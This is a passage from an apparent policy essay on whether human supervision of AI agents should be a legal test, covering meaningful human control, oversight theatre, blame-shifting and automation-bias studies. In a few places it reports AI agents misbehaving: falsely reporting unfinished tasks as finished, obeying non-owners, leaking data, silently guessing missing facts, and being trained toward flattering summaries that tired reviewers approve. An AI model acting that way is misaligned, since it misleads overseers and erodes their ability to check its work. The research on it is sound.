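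The result also conflicts with what people who propose keeping AI a tool generally assume, which is that a system becomes less autonomous as people supervise it more. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven think high autonomy and human control can and should go together. If they are right, a law could require control without limiting autonomy, and a legislator worried about autonomy itself would have to limit it directly.

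### What a court could ask about the office agent

The philosophers wrote their conditions for designers and policymakers, but the conditions turn into questions that a lawyer could put to a witness. On tracking, a court could ask the company:

- Which considerations was the agent supposed to respond to, and had anybody written them down before the disputed action?
- Would the agent have acted differently if the facts had been different? For an invoice, the company could present the agent with the same case many times, with and without a delivery note.
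- Did the results over several months fit the company's wider policies as well as its instructions? An agent might apply every hiring rule correctly and still reject nearly everybody who had taken time off to raise children.
- When the company changed its policy, did the agent's behaviour change, and how soon?

The delivery-note test does not require anyone to know what the employee was thinking. A system that paid 98 times out of 100 with the note and 97 times out of 100 without it was not responding to the note, whereas one that paid only twice out of 100 without it was. The company should test the agent and the reviewer together, because a good reviewer may respond to the note when the agent does not.

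On tracing, the court could ask:

- Who understood, before the agent started work, what it could do and where it was likely to fail?
- Did that same person know that she would have to answer for the results?
- Did she have the training and time to act on what she knew?

In the office case as it stands, nobody clearly satisfies the tracing questions. The employee will fail the question about understanding unless the company has taught her how the agent works, and with 24 seconds per action she fails the question about time. She may only be there to take the blame. Somebody else could satisfy tracing, perhaps the manager who bought and configured the agent, but only if that person understood the agent and accepted responsibility for explaining its mistakes. If the company cannot name such a person, the agent is unsupervised even if it never makes a mistake.

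### Is the standard too vague for a statute?

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven offered their theory to make meaningful human control less vague. It did, but their conditions still refer to "relevant" reasons and imply a "sufficient" response to them, and they concede that both depend on the setting. For instance, a care robot should be more sensitive to a person's distress than a shop robot. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio go further and treat tracking and tracing as criteria that a system can satisfy to a greater or lesser extent, whereas a statute usually requires a yes-or-no answer.

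Courts turn matters of degree into verdicts, as when they decide whether a driver took reasonable care. Many earlier cases and a common understanding of driving guide them, but neither exists yet for AI agents. Baum and colleagues' agenda supplies part of what is missing. If a company has to write down its reasons in advance, a court can compare the agent's behaviour with the document instead of working out the relevant reasons from nothing. However, the company would be setting the standard by which its agent is judged. A one-line agenda such as "process invoices efficiently" would be easy to satisfy, so regulators would probably have to specify minimum contents for each kind of use.

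Tracing is the less vague of the two conditions. Whether a named person knew of a particular limitation is an ordinary question of fact that witnesses and documents can settle.

### Control by the wrong people

Tracking requires only that the reasons be human, so a system can be under meaningful human control while pursuing a bad goal. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept this consequence. Their example is a commander who knowingly uses a weapon that can't comply with the laws of war because she wants the advantage from an unlawful attack. The weapon serves her purposes and she understands what it will do, so both conditions hold and she is clearly culpable.

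A criminal who approves every step of a billion-dollar cyberattack also has meaningful human control over it, so on this view the wording of SB 53's branch on unsupervised conduct rightly excludes that attack. This doesn't settle whether the law is sensible. Meaningful human control separates harms that people cause through machines from harms that nobody is properly directing, and ordinary criminal law already deals with the first kind. A legislator who wants developers to plan for both kinds needs a definition of catastrophic risk that doesn't depend on supervision.

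More troubling, the relevant person can be anyone in the chain, including a designer or a policymaker. An AI developer could argue that its agent follows the developer's own policies wherever customers use it, and that its engineers understand the agent and accept responsibility for it. Every copy would then count as supervised, whatever the customers did. Baum and colleagues' emphasis on roles helps to answer this. The engineers' role gives them reasons to build safe software, but not a finance manager's reasons to check a particular supplier. A statute could go further and require that somebody satisfy tracing for each deployment.

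Baum and colleagues restrict their theory in a way that matters more for companies. It covers a single person who supervises one or more agents in an identifiable setting, but not principals that are institutions, several people who share the oversight, or agents that negotiate with one another. Most businesses that use agents would fall into at least one of these excluded cases. The finance manager fits the theory only because her company gave her alone the agenda, the inspections and the responsibility. That may be a good reason for the law to require companies to appoint one such person, but the theory doesn't yet cover an agenda that five departments write together.

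### Paper control

A company can produce an agenda, an inspection schedule and a file of revisions that look like control without controlling anything. Baum and colleagues call this danger oversight theatre. They reply that an agenda that gives reasons looks different from a compliance form, that reading for patterns differs from keeping records, and that the principal remains answerable even if her supervision was only for show. They claim only that these features make oversight theatre easier to identify, not that they prevent it.

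That is a fair claim, but it depends on somebody checking. The robo-signers' paperwork looked good until lawyers questioned them in 2010, and copying an agenda from a template would take less work than 1,200 clicks a day. Tests of the agent's behaviour, like the one with the delivery note, offer better protection than the documents, because a template doesn't change what the agent does with a false invoice.

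The record being inspected may also be false. Baum and colleagues cite a study in which researchers deliberately tried to make working agents fail and found eleven kinds of failure, including disclosing sensitive information, obeying people who were not their owners, and reporting unfinished tasks as finished. If the office agent falsely reports that it matched an invoice to a delivery, the finance manager can read the record every Friday and find that it agrees with her agenda. To catch the error, she would need evidence from outside the agent, such as the warehouse's list of deliveries.

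Baum and colleagues suggest that current agents do not meet a demanding reading of their requirements, but they do not think this justifies relaxing them. They argue that if high-risk agents need anticipatory oversight and today's systems can't support it, companies should delay using those agents until the systems can. They leave open whether Article 14 would require the same. So although this view does not require live approval, it may currently permit fewer high-risk agents than a rule that only requires a person to click to approve an action.

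## The view that supervision should not be the legal test

The fifth view is that lawmakers should stop asking whether a human supervised a system, because knowing this helps little in judging whether the system is safe. Supporters argue that people cannot reliably do the reviewing that the laws expect. Governments and companies treat the reviewer as a safeguard anyway, and so adopt systems they would otherwise have rejected. The reviewer then takes the blame when one of those systems causes harm.

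Critics who accept this whole argument still disagree about the remedy. Some would fix supervision, while others would stop counting it in a system's favour.

### Forty-one policies that rely on a reviewer

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) covers 41 laws, bills and official documents on how people should oversee the algorithms that public bodies use. Green uses "oversight" to mean a person's judgement at the moment software produces a particular prediction or decision. His criticism therefore doesn't apply to a finance manager who writes an agent's rules beforehand and checks the results on Fridays.

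Twenty of the documents restrict "solely" automated decisions, as Article 22 does. Green objects, as others have, that a token reviewer satisfies this wording, and he adds that officials already make the final decision in many of the most disputed cases, such as those in criminal courts. Another 14 documents stress the reviewer's freedom to overrule the software, but most of the research he cites finds that people use that freedom badly.

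The other seven call for "meaningful" involvement, but none defines it precisely. Colorado's 2026 law and the ICO's draft guidance have since gone into more detail, but Green's main objection still applies to them, because a definition can describe what a good reviewer does without showing that ordinary people can do it.

His evidence mostly concerns predictions, such as whether a defendant will be arrested again, and it predates today's AI agents. Nobody can check such a prediction when it is made, but an employee with enough time can compare an invoice with a delivery note. The claim that people can't do the job is probably too strong for some of an office agent's work.

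### How a reviewer can make a bad system acceptable

Green's best example of false reassurance is *State v. Loomis*, which the Wisconsin Supreme Court decided in 2016. The trial judge had seen a score from COMPAS, a program that estimates how likely a defendant is to be arrested again. The justices worried about the program's errors and biases, but they allowed judges to consult the scores as long as they kept their discretion and saw a list of warnings. The justices upheld Loomis's sentence because the trial court would have imposed the same one without the score.

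Green thinks this reasoning is circular. If a score is never allowed to change a sentence, judges have no reason to look at it. If it is allowed to, the court has to decide whether the program is good enough to affect how long somebody spends in prison. The judge's discretion allowed the court to avoid that decision.

He concludes from cases like this that officials should improve or stop using any program they trust only because people will often override it.

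### Who takes the blame

Elish (2019) argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* that a human operator can absorb the blame for an accident, which protects the technology and the people behind it. The term reverses the role of a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

One of her cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators shut off the emergency pumps because they thought too much water was flowing, which made the accident much worse. But the control room had no instrument that showed whether water covered the reactor core. The accident started with clogged filters, which managers knew had been failing for weeks, and they had chosen not to shut the reactor down. Within two weeks, the Los Angeles Times ran a front-page headline blaming the accident primarily on "human error".

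In *Humans in the Loop* (2023), Crootof, Kaminski and Price credit Elish and Tim Hwang with a related term, "liability sponge", for a person who absorbs legal or moral responsibility without real power over the outcome. A moral crumple zone is similar but also shields somebody else. If a company disciplines an employee for a payment she had no time to check, she is a liability sponge, and she is also a moral crumple zone if the discipline diverts attention from the manager who set her workload.

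The same thing happened, at least in part, after a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. The software had failed to classify the pedestrian correctly, and the safety driver was streaming a television show instead of watching the road. According to Htin's *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*, Uber reached a civil settlement with the victim's family, while prosecutors charged the driver with negligent homicide. The driver bore some blame, but Uber had assigned one person to monitor a car that usually drove itself, and inattention was a foreseeable result.

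Green adds a case from Detroit, where police arrested the wrong man because of a false facial-recognition match. The software companies and the police chief blamed the officers' poor investigation, although the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green argues that rules on human oversight would shift blame onto front-line staff even if those staff were good at catching errors, because the rules draw attention away from whoever chose the system. The previous view's tracing condition is one attempt to prevent this shift.

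### Repairing supervision

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) accept much of this diagnosis in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* but draw a different conclusion. They summarise the problem as "oversight degrades the overseer". Mitchell also co-wrote *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*.

An agent's user has a task to finish and must also supervise the agent doing it. The agent produces plans, tool calls and explanations faster than the user can read them, and keeps asking for permission. Users tire and begin to approve requests by habit, and those who stop doing the work themselves lose some of the skill they need to judge it.

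Mitchell and colleagues describe how training could make this worse. Developers often train models on human feedback and judge agents partly by how users respond. A tired user tends to approve a confident summary that is easy to skim. If developers count that approval as success, they reward the agent for writing more such summaries, which makes the next user less careful. Mitchell and colleagues call this a potential loop and cite research on parts of it, including evidence that people prefer and trust models that flatter them, but they cite no study that follows an agent through the whole cycle.

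Mitchell and colleagues want developers and employers to share responsibility for fixing the problem. Developers could have users record their own view before they see the agent's recommendation, and could group related actions for users to judge together. Employers could schedule breaks, rotate staff, have them practise without AI and drop targets that reward fast approval. Employers should also avoid assigning the review to anyone who benefits when the agent's work is approved. Mitchell and colleagues concede that users may dislike some of these measures.

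Mitchell and colleagues argue that nobody has demonstrated that better-trained models will make human overseers unnecessary, though some people expect it. They add that a model trained on the preferences of careless reviewers would learn to please those reviewers. They would therefore keep supervision and demand much more of the companies that rely on it.

Crootof and colleagues, who are law professors, take a position between repairing the supervision test and abandoning it. They warn lawmakers about the "MABA-MABA trap", named after engineers' lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". Adding a person to a machine can combine the weaknesses of both as easily as their strengths, but a lawmaker who reads such a list may expect only the strengths. In several American states, for example, doctors must consult a program that scores patients' risk of misusing opioids. Its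 maker insists that the doctor decides, but a doctor who overrules a high score risks prosecution for overprescribing.

They recommend that lawmakers first say what the human is there to do, and then regulate the person, the software and the workplace as one system. If that would cost too much, they suggest a different kind of rule.

### What the law could look at instead

Green has the most developed alternative, which he calls institutional oversight. Before a public agency may use an algorithm for high-stakes decisions, it must justify the choice in writing. Some uses would be off limits whatever the safeguards, and he would include police facial recognition. For the rest, the agency asks how much individual discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is, given the stakes:

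- If the decision needs little discretion and the algorithm is trustworthy, software may make most or all of the decisions.
- If the decision needs a lot of discretion and the algorithm is untrustworthy, people should decide alone.
- In the mixed cases people decide by default, and the algorithm gets a role only if experiments show that it improves their decisions.

Under Green's proposal, an agency that plans to have a human reviewer must test the reviewer and the algorithm together before using them. The public or an elected body then has to approve the plan. Green's model is Cambridge, Massachusetts, where city departments can use surveillance technology only after a public report, a public discussion and the city council's approval.

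Green doesn't want algorithms to run without people. An agency may still use a human reviewer, but her presence shouldn't count in the agency's favor until it has shown that she makes a difference.

Mitchell and colleagues give a reason to doubt that this would work for agents. Developers build agents to handle tasks that nobody specified in advance, so no test can cover every sequence of actions, and thorough testing of long tasks costs more than most users of agents can afford. They therefore want a person involved while the agent runs. A company could respond by restricting the agent enough to make it testable, for instance by letting it pay only listed suppliers and only up to a set amount. These limits would then provide much of the protection, even when the employee is tired.

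Another option is to rely on liability after harm occurs. American courts often use the Learned Hand formula, under which a party is negligent if *B* < *P* × *L*, where *B* is the burden of a precaution, *P* the probability of harm and *L* the size of the loss. Htin, a lawyer who specialises in AI governance, points out that nobody knows what *B* is when a doctor has to verify a pattern that human eyes can't see. Htin proposes that when an AI causes harm that nobody can explain, courts should presume the developer was negligent unless it shows that it followed a recognised risk-management standard. *Humans Outside the Loop*, an article in the Yale Journal of Law & Technology, also proposes shifting liability from the people in the loop to those outside it.

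Htin prefers this to strict liability, which would make developers pay for misuse they could not have foreseen. The drawback is that a developer with good paperwork may escape liability. Damages are also a poor remedy for catastrophes.

If the Legislature adopted this view and deleted the words about human oversight, intervention or supervision from SB 53, the definition would cover any sufficiently large cyberattack that a frontier model carried out, even if a criminal approved every step. Courts would no longer have to interpret those words, but developers would have to plan for many crimes that people direct. The statute would also no longer single out machines that act with nobody in charge, which seems to be what the clause was for.

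Proposals to keep AI a tool would have to change more. They could ban an ability, such as writing and running new code, whether or not somebody clicks "approve", which would close the easiest way around the rule. But this would also treat a company that supervises its agent well the same as one that doesn't supervise at all, so neither would have much reason to spend money on supervision except to avoid lawsuits.

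### Reasons to keep a human anyway

Crootof and colleagues give several reasons besides correcting errors for putting a person in the loop. The person may be there to explain decisions, to respect the dignity of the people affected, to answer for the outcome or to slow the process down. A reviewer who never improves accuracy could still be worth having for one of these purposes.

On the strong version of the argument from dignity, a decision is more respectful just because a human made it. In *A Warm Body in the Loop* (Verfassungsblog, 2025), Sebastian Schwemer and Ida Koivisto question this kind of trust in people. They suspect that European lawmakers tolerate human flaws because they are familiar, and may overlook cases where well-designed software would do better. The weaker version is more convincing. A person can listen to someone's circumstances and respond to them, which matters to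 a job applicant with an unusual career. But the reviewer needs time to listen, and few applicants would feel respected if they learned that a person had spent 24 seconds on them.

The law can protect people's ability to contest decisions, and keep someone accountable for them, without requiring a human in every decision. Colorado's right to human review after a refusal lets people contest decisions, though only if they ask for the review. Crootof and colleagues think a reviewer can fairly be held accountable for a decision if she has the power, information, judgement and time to make it. If she lacks these, it is better to hold the manager who set up the system accountable.

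Some data support the argument that a weak check is better than none. Michigan's unemployment agency used a program called MIDAS to accuse people of fraud. It sent questionnaires to online mailboxes that many of them never checked, and when they didn't reply, the state began taking money from their wages and tax refunds. According to Crootof and colleagues, an audit found that 93% of the accusations made without human involvement were wrong, compared with 44% of those a human reviewed. The state later agreed to involve a person in every finding of fraud. The reviewed cases may have differed from the others, so human review may not explain all of this large gap.

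A weak check can also be worth its cost. If the office employee costs $30 an hour, each 24-second approval costs 20 cents. If one invoice in 100 is wrong and each wrong one loses the company $1,000, her checks cover their cost when she stops only 2% of the wrong ones.

Green could reply that an agency that is wrong 44% of the time shouldn't be accusing anybody. Both sides have a point, because they are making different comparisons. A poor reviewer is usually better than no reviewer if the agency would use the system either way. But if the agency adopted the system only because a reviewer made it look safe, the fair comparison is with not having the system, and by that comparison the reviewer may have done harm.

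The sceptics' argument is strongest against laws that exempt a system because a human is involved, since these reward token review. It is much weaker against provisions such as Article 14 of the EU AI Act, which add supervision to a system's other obligations. A legislator could require a human reviewer without relaxing any other rule in return.

### The verdict on the office agent

Sceptics would drop the question of whether the employee supervises the agent. Green designed his process for public agencies, but a regulator could put its questions to a company. Hotel bookings need little discretion, so the agent could make them alone if tests showed it was reliable enough. Hiring needs a lot of discretion, so people should decide, and the agent could help only if trials showed that its help improved their decisions. For invoices, the company would have to test the agent and the employee together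 at 1,200 proposals a day, and might find that she stopped almost none of the 12 mistakes.

Crootof and colleagues would ask the company what its reviewer is there to do. If her job is to slow the agent down, she does it well, because the agent can act only as fast as she clicks. If her job is to catch errors, the company has designed the job badly, and Mitchell and colleagues would have the company give her fewer decisions, regular breaks and no targets for clearing the queue.

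If the law dropped supervision as a test, her approvals would not exempt the agent from any rule or make it count as a tool. The company would need the same permission and the same evidence of safety with or without her, and it could not cite her name in the log to reduce what it owed for a misdirected payment.

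## Do human reviewers catch the machine's errors?

The case for dropping supervision as a legal test rests on the claim that people cannot reliably find a machine's mistakes. Psychologists have been testing that claim since the 1990s, first in simulated cockpits and later with radiologists, recruiters and programmers.

A reviewer makes an error of commission when she follows wrong advice, and an error of omission when she misses a problem because the machine didn't flag it. The office employee makes an error of commission if she approves payment for goods that never arrived. She makes an error of omission if the agent overlooks an urgent complaint and she doesn't notice. She could hardly notice it, because her queue contains only what the agent proposes. The 12 wrong actions a day don't include anything the agent failed to do.

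### Simulated flights

Linda Skitka, a psychologist at the University of Illinois at Chicago, ran the best-known early experiment with Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick. Skitka's *Automation*, a report for NASA, describes how 80 students each flew eight short simulated flights on a desktop computer. They kept a marker on a moving target with a joystick, and pressed buttons when the plane passed certain points on a map or when a gauge entered its red zone. Half of them also had an automated aid that told them when something needed a response and what to do. The researchers warned this group that the aid, unlike the gauges, could be wrong.

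Across 100 events, the aid missed six and gave the wrong instruction on another six. Students with the aid overlooked 41% of the events it missed, while students without it overlooked 3% of the same events. When the aid gave a wrong instruction, students followed it 65% of the time, although the correct reading was on the same screen. All but one student followed at least one wrong instruction.

Overrating the aid doesn't explain this. On average the students guessed that its instructions were right 82% of the time, when the true figure was 94%. The aid also raised their overall score, from about 84 correct responses per 100 events to about 89, even though it made them much worse at handling the events it got wrong.

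Professional pilots did no better in a separate simulation described in Aviation Today (2000). They flew from Los Angeles to San Francisco with displays much like those of a Boeing 747-400, and the researchers reminded them beforehand of five other signs of an engine fire. When the alert system falsely reported a fire, nearly all of them shut down an engine, yet they wrote in a questionnaire afterwards that an alert alone was not enough to diagnose a fire. They had the training, information and authority that laws on meaningful review require.

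Formalists expect people to take care if they have to answer for what they sign. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested something close to this by making some pilots accountable for their performance, and it made no significant difference. Pilots who said they felt accountable did check the automation more often and make fewer errors, but this emerged only when the researchers looked back through the data, and careful pilots may be the ones who feel accountable. Pilots also tended to remember seeing confirming signs that had never appeared, so a reviewer who testifies in good faith that she checked an invoice may be wrong.

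Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that two-person crews made errors of omission and commission as often as people working alone. Training about automation bias reduced errors of commission but not errors of omission. The EU's AI Act has two people verify a biometric match separately, which may work better than having them work side by side.

Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey (2010) reviewed this research in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*. They concluded that experts are susceptible as well as novices, and that training and instructions don't prevent the problem. They attributed much of it to divided attention, since people monitor a machine worst when other tasks compete for their time. That counts slightly in the office employee's favour, because reviewing is all she does.

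### Risk scores and job applicants

Ben Green, who wrote the survey of 41 oversight policies, had earlier studied how people use risk scores like the one the judge saw in *Loomis*. In *Disparate Interactions* (2019), he and Yiling Chen asked people online to predict the risk that criminal defendants posed, with or without an algorithm's prediction. Those who saw the prediction were free to disagree with it, and on average their own predictions were still less accurate than the algorithm's. They couldn't judge how accurate the algorithm or their own predictions were. Seeing the algorithm's predictions also led them to predict higher risk for Black defendants and lower risk for white ones. The participants were not judges, who might have done better.

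In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues describe an experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. It tested 1,411 human-resources and banking professionals in Germany and Italy who review applications for a living. Each made 12 choices between two applicants for a job or a loan. The applicants were real people who had earlier done timed arithmetic or decided how much of a loan to repay, and the researchers paid the professionals according to how well a chosen applicant had done.

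About a third of the professionals decided alone. Another third had advice from a "generic" AI that took gender and nationality into account and strongly favoured men. The rest had advice from a "fair" AI that ignored both. The researchers warned those using the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate, but they followed its advice as often as the third group followed the fair AI's, and their oversight did not prevent its discrimination. The fair AI reduced gender bias in the final choices but not nationality bias, because people overrode its advice to suit their own preferences.

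The professionals followed the AI's advice in only about 55% of cases, so they were not simply approving its choices. Picking one of the two applicants at random would have matched the AI about half the time. The professionals often overrode the AI, but not especially when its advice was unfair. Regulators who check for token review by measuring how often reviewers agree with the software would have found nothing wrong.

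In follow-up interviews, participants said they put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness, and asked for better guidance on when to override the AI. The EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) concludes that oversight by individuals is insufficient. Its recommendations include giving decision-makers data on their own performance.

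### Radiologists, false alarms and missed cancers

Some of the clearest measurements come from radiology, because researchers can use scans they already know the right answer to. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating that the radiologists believed an AI had produced. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

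In a smaller experiment, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked at 20 brain scans with and without AI. Some of the AI's findings were false alarms. The table shows, by reader experience, how often readers gave the right rating in the mammogram study and how often they rated the scans with false alarms as unremarkable in the aneurysm study.

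| Readers | Dratsch and colleagues: right suggestion | Wrong suggestion | Aneurysm scans: without AI | With a false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 63.3% | 23.3% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 60.0% | 46.7% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 63.3% | 63.3% |

Experience helped in both studies. In the aneurysm study it removed the effect, but there were only a few readers at each experience level. In the mammogram study, even very experienced radiologists gave the wrong rating more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong.

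Those are errors of commission. *Automation bias in action*, a study by Taib, Partridge and colleagues published in July 2026, also measured errors of omission. Ten readers from the English and wider NHS breast-screening service, with a median of 14 years' experience, read mammograms unaided and then, six weeks later, with a commercial AI tool. Of the cancers that the tool missed, the readers caught a median of 71% unaided and 39% with the tool, according to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*. Eye-tracking showed that they looked at these images slightly less when they used the tool.

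The false alarms did no such damage, as readers correctly cleared 39% of the healthy cases that the tool wrongly flagged, compared with 21% when they read without it. An experienced reader can examine the spot that an alarm marks and dismiss it, but she has no spot to examine when the tool misses a cancer. This suggests that a reviewer is more useful for checking what a system flags than for finding what it overlooks, at least if she is good at the underlying task.

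A reviewer can also see the facts correctly and still approve the wrong action. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, radiology residents saw incorrect risk estimates from a language model. In 19.4% of the cases they had classified correctly, they changed the patient's treatment plan to fit the estimate. Approving an agent's actions is more like choosing a treatment than classifying a scan.

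### Checking the work of AI agents

The two kinds of error are harder to tell apart with AI agents, because a reviewer often accepts faulty work after an automatic check has failed to flag it. In the best experiment on this so far, *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people with at least basic Python skills used a coding agent to complete six programming tasks. The agent's code was correct in two tasks. In two others it had a fault that made the automatic checks fail, with a comment that explained the problem. In the last two it had a defect that broke a less obvious requirement but passed the checks. The instructions said that the checks covered only basic functions.

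Participants found and fixed 28 of 71 silent defects, or 39%. In 79% of the cases they missed, they rated their confidence at four or five out of five. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it.

Beginners in Python caught 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. People who often delegated work to AI agents were no better at checking it than others. This suggests that users may not learn to supervise agents just by using them.

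Two other results suggest that attention can come back, at least briefly. The catch rate rose from 28% in the first three tasks to 51% in the last three, after participants had seen how their first solutions did. Either feedback or practice may explain the improvement. Participants also caught 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a task with a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. People seem to look harder for a short time after seeing the machine fail, though these numbers are small and the 11 defects were seen by just six people.

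Interfaces have not yet solved the problem. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of an agent that browses the web, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of 12 attempts ended with a wrong answer. In six of those, the agent estimated the youth price because it couldn't find the real one, and only three participants noticed.

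The researchers then tried different ways of summarising the agent's work. Reviewers spotted 39% of wrong answers when shown a flowchart of the steps and 65% when shown a checklist of requirements and assumptions. The comparison is rough because the tasks differed between layouts. People who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process looked reasonable.

For the last study, the researchers built a fuller interface around the checklist, with links to the evidence for each item. Reviewers found errors faster, but their overall accuracy barely changed, at 77% compared with 73% with the ordinary display. When they wrongly accepted an answer, they were more confident in it, at 4.8 out of 7 compared with 3.6. With so few participants, a modest gain in accuracy might have gone undetected. Still, a company could buy such an interface in good faith and end up with reviewers who are faster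 and more confident but no better at catching mistakes.

### Explanations, and deciding before the machine does

European and British guidance expects reviewers to understand how a system reached its output, but explanations do not always help them catch errors. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises research showing that explanations can make people rely on AI too much, and that they reduce over-reliance when checking the answer is easy compared with doing the task from scratch. If an agent shows the delivery note beside the invoice, the employee can check the invoice in seconds. A paragraph on why it rejected a job applicant may persuade her, but she would still have to read the CV to know whether the rejection was right.

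Another approach is to make people commit to an answer before they see the machine's. Psychologists call this a cognitive forcing function, and according to *Trusting the Tool* it also reduces over-reliance. But some over-reliance remains. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated the proportion of tumour cells in tissue samples, and in 67 of 560 assessments they changed their initial view to match contrary advice from an AI. The advice corrected a mistake in 29 of those assessments and led them to abandon a correct answer in the other 38.

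The paper reports an automation bias rate of about 7% across 560 assessments. Those include cases where the AI was right and cases where the expert was already wrong, so the share of initially correct experts who gave way to a wrong AI must have been higher. Time pressure didn't make the experts give way more often, but it appeared to make the resulting errors larger.

Deciding first also takes time that the office employee doesn't have, though the company could reserve the method for the few dozen proposals that most need judgement.

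### Losing the skill to review

In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described an irony of automation. The more a machine does, the less practice its operator gets, and so the less able she is to step in when it fails. Mitchell and colleagues apply this to AI agents. Lost practice could matter because, in the Python experiment, participants' own skill predicted what errors they caught.

The most direct evidence of such a loss comes from medicine. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) examines four Polish centres that introduced AI to help doctors spot growths that can become cancerous. It compares examinations that experienced doctors did without the AI, before and after its introduction. Doctors found such growths in 28.4% of patients in the three months before the AI arrived and in 22.4% in the three months after.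 The study was observational, so changes in patients or workload may explain part of the fall.

Evidence about office work and programming is thinner. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. These habits don't prove that the developers had lost skill. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox*, an opinion piece, asks when a lawyer who spends two years reviewing AI-drafted contracts would lose the ability to notice a missing clause. Nobody seems to have measured this. Loss of skill matters for the law because a reviewer who was competent when the company appointed her may not be competent two years later, and few of the legal definitions require anyone to check again.

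### When human review does help

*When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments that compared people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination did better than people alone but worse than the better of the two. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues cite it as finding that teams do worse than either alone, which overstates the result. Combining people and AI tended to improve results when people were better at the task and worsen them when the AI was better. The losses were concentrated in tasks that involved making a decision, which is what a reviewer does.

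This suggests that lawmakers writing rules on supervision should ask whether the reviewer is better than the system at the decision in question. A finance clerk with a delivery note in front of her probably is, while a clerk guessing whether a stranger will repay a loan may not be. But the averages in the meta-analysis measure total accuracy, and a lawmaker may care more about a few catastrophic mistakes than about many small ones.

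Some experiments with more realistic tools had more favourable results. In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search*, radiologists read 150 mammography examinations, half of them with cancer, and were more accurate with an approved AI system than without it. The AI in Taib and colleagues' study was wrong on 28 of 60 cases. The two results are compatible, because an AI that helps on most cases can raise overall accuracy while making readers worse on those it gets wrong, as the aid did for Skitka's students.

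According to *AI Consilium* (2026), access to the language model GPT-4 didn't significantly improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning in one randomised trial, but in another it improved their decisions about patient care, though they took longer. In a 2026 trial, doctors diagnosed better with AI, whether they consulted it before or after forming their own opinion.

Some groups also resist wrong advice better than others. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), participants identified objects with the help of an AI that was sometimes wrong. Cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point were significantly less likely than members of the public to follow its mistakes. The cadets' training may explain this, or the academy may select people who are harder to sway.

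Outside the laboratory, the most encouraging recent case is from a 2026 test by the UK AI Security Institute, in which a human maintainer, the person who decides which changes go into a software project, rejected malicious code. One rejection can't establish a catch rate, but in this case human approval did prevent harm. The job also suits review unusually well, because maintainers tend to know their project closely and refusing a doubtful change normally has little downside for them. The office employee has the same power to refuse, but she has a queue to clear and her employer has told her to expect the agent to be right.

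### What a laboratory can say about a paid reviewer

*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) criticizes most empirical work on oversight for relying on controlled studies of artificial checking tasks. Participants in these experiments can be worse at catching errors than reviewers at work, because they have little at stake, use an unfamiliar screen and can't ask a colleague. But they also know that somebody is watching them, and often that the machine will make mistakes, which can make them better at it.

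The biggest difference between these experiments and the office is probably the error rate. The suggested rating was wrong on 12 of 40 mammograms in the main part of Dratsch and colleagues' experiment, and the coding agent's work was faulty in four tasks out of six, while the office agent is wrong once in 100 proposals. People are worse at finding things that rarely appear. In an experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues (2005), volunteers searching simulated baggage images for tools missed 7% of them when half the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. So the office employee may catch a smaller share of errors than the laboratory results suggest.

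For other purposes, the experiments are too harsh. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, warns against applying the mammogram figures directly to practice because the AI was simulated. A real hospital would stop using a tool that was wrong so often. A paid reviewer also has time to learn things that a participant doesn't. After a month, the office employee would know which suppliers send duplicate invoices, which would help her catch some of the 12 mistakes.

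Comparisons within an experiment are safer to apply to other settings than the percentages it reports. Reviewers' confidence was a poor guide to whether they had caught a defect, and skill in the underlying task helped in several studies. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds that the size and persistence of automation bias seem to vary with the task, the interface and accountability, which is a good reason not to write any single catch rate into a statute.

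If the employee caught errors at the programmers' 39% rate, she would stop about five of the 12 wrong actions a day. But the programmers spent nearly six minutes even on tasks where they missed the defect, more than 14 times as long as she has. Her tasks are mostly simpler, which may partly make up for the difference. None of these experiments followed a reviewer through months of nearly correct proposals, so a company that claims a catch rate for her would have to measure it in her own queue, for instance by planting known errors.

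## What happens to approval when the volume grows

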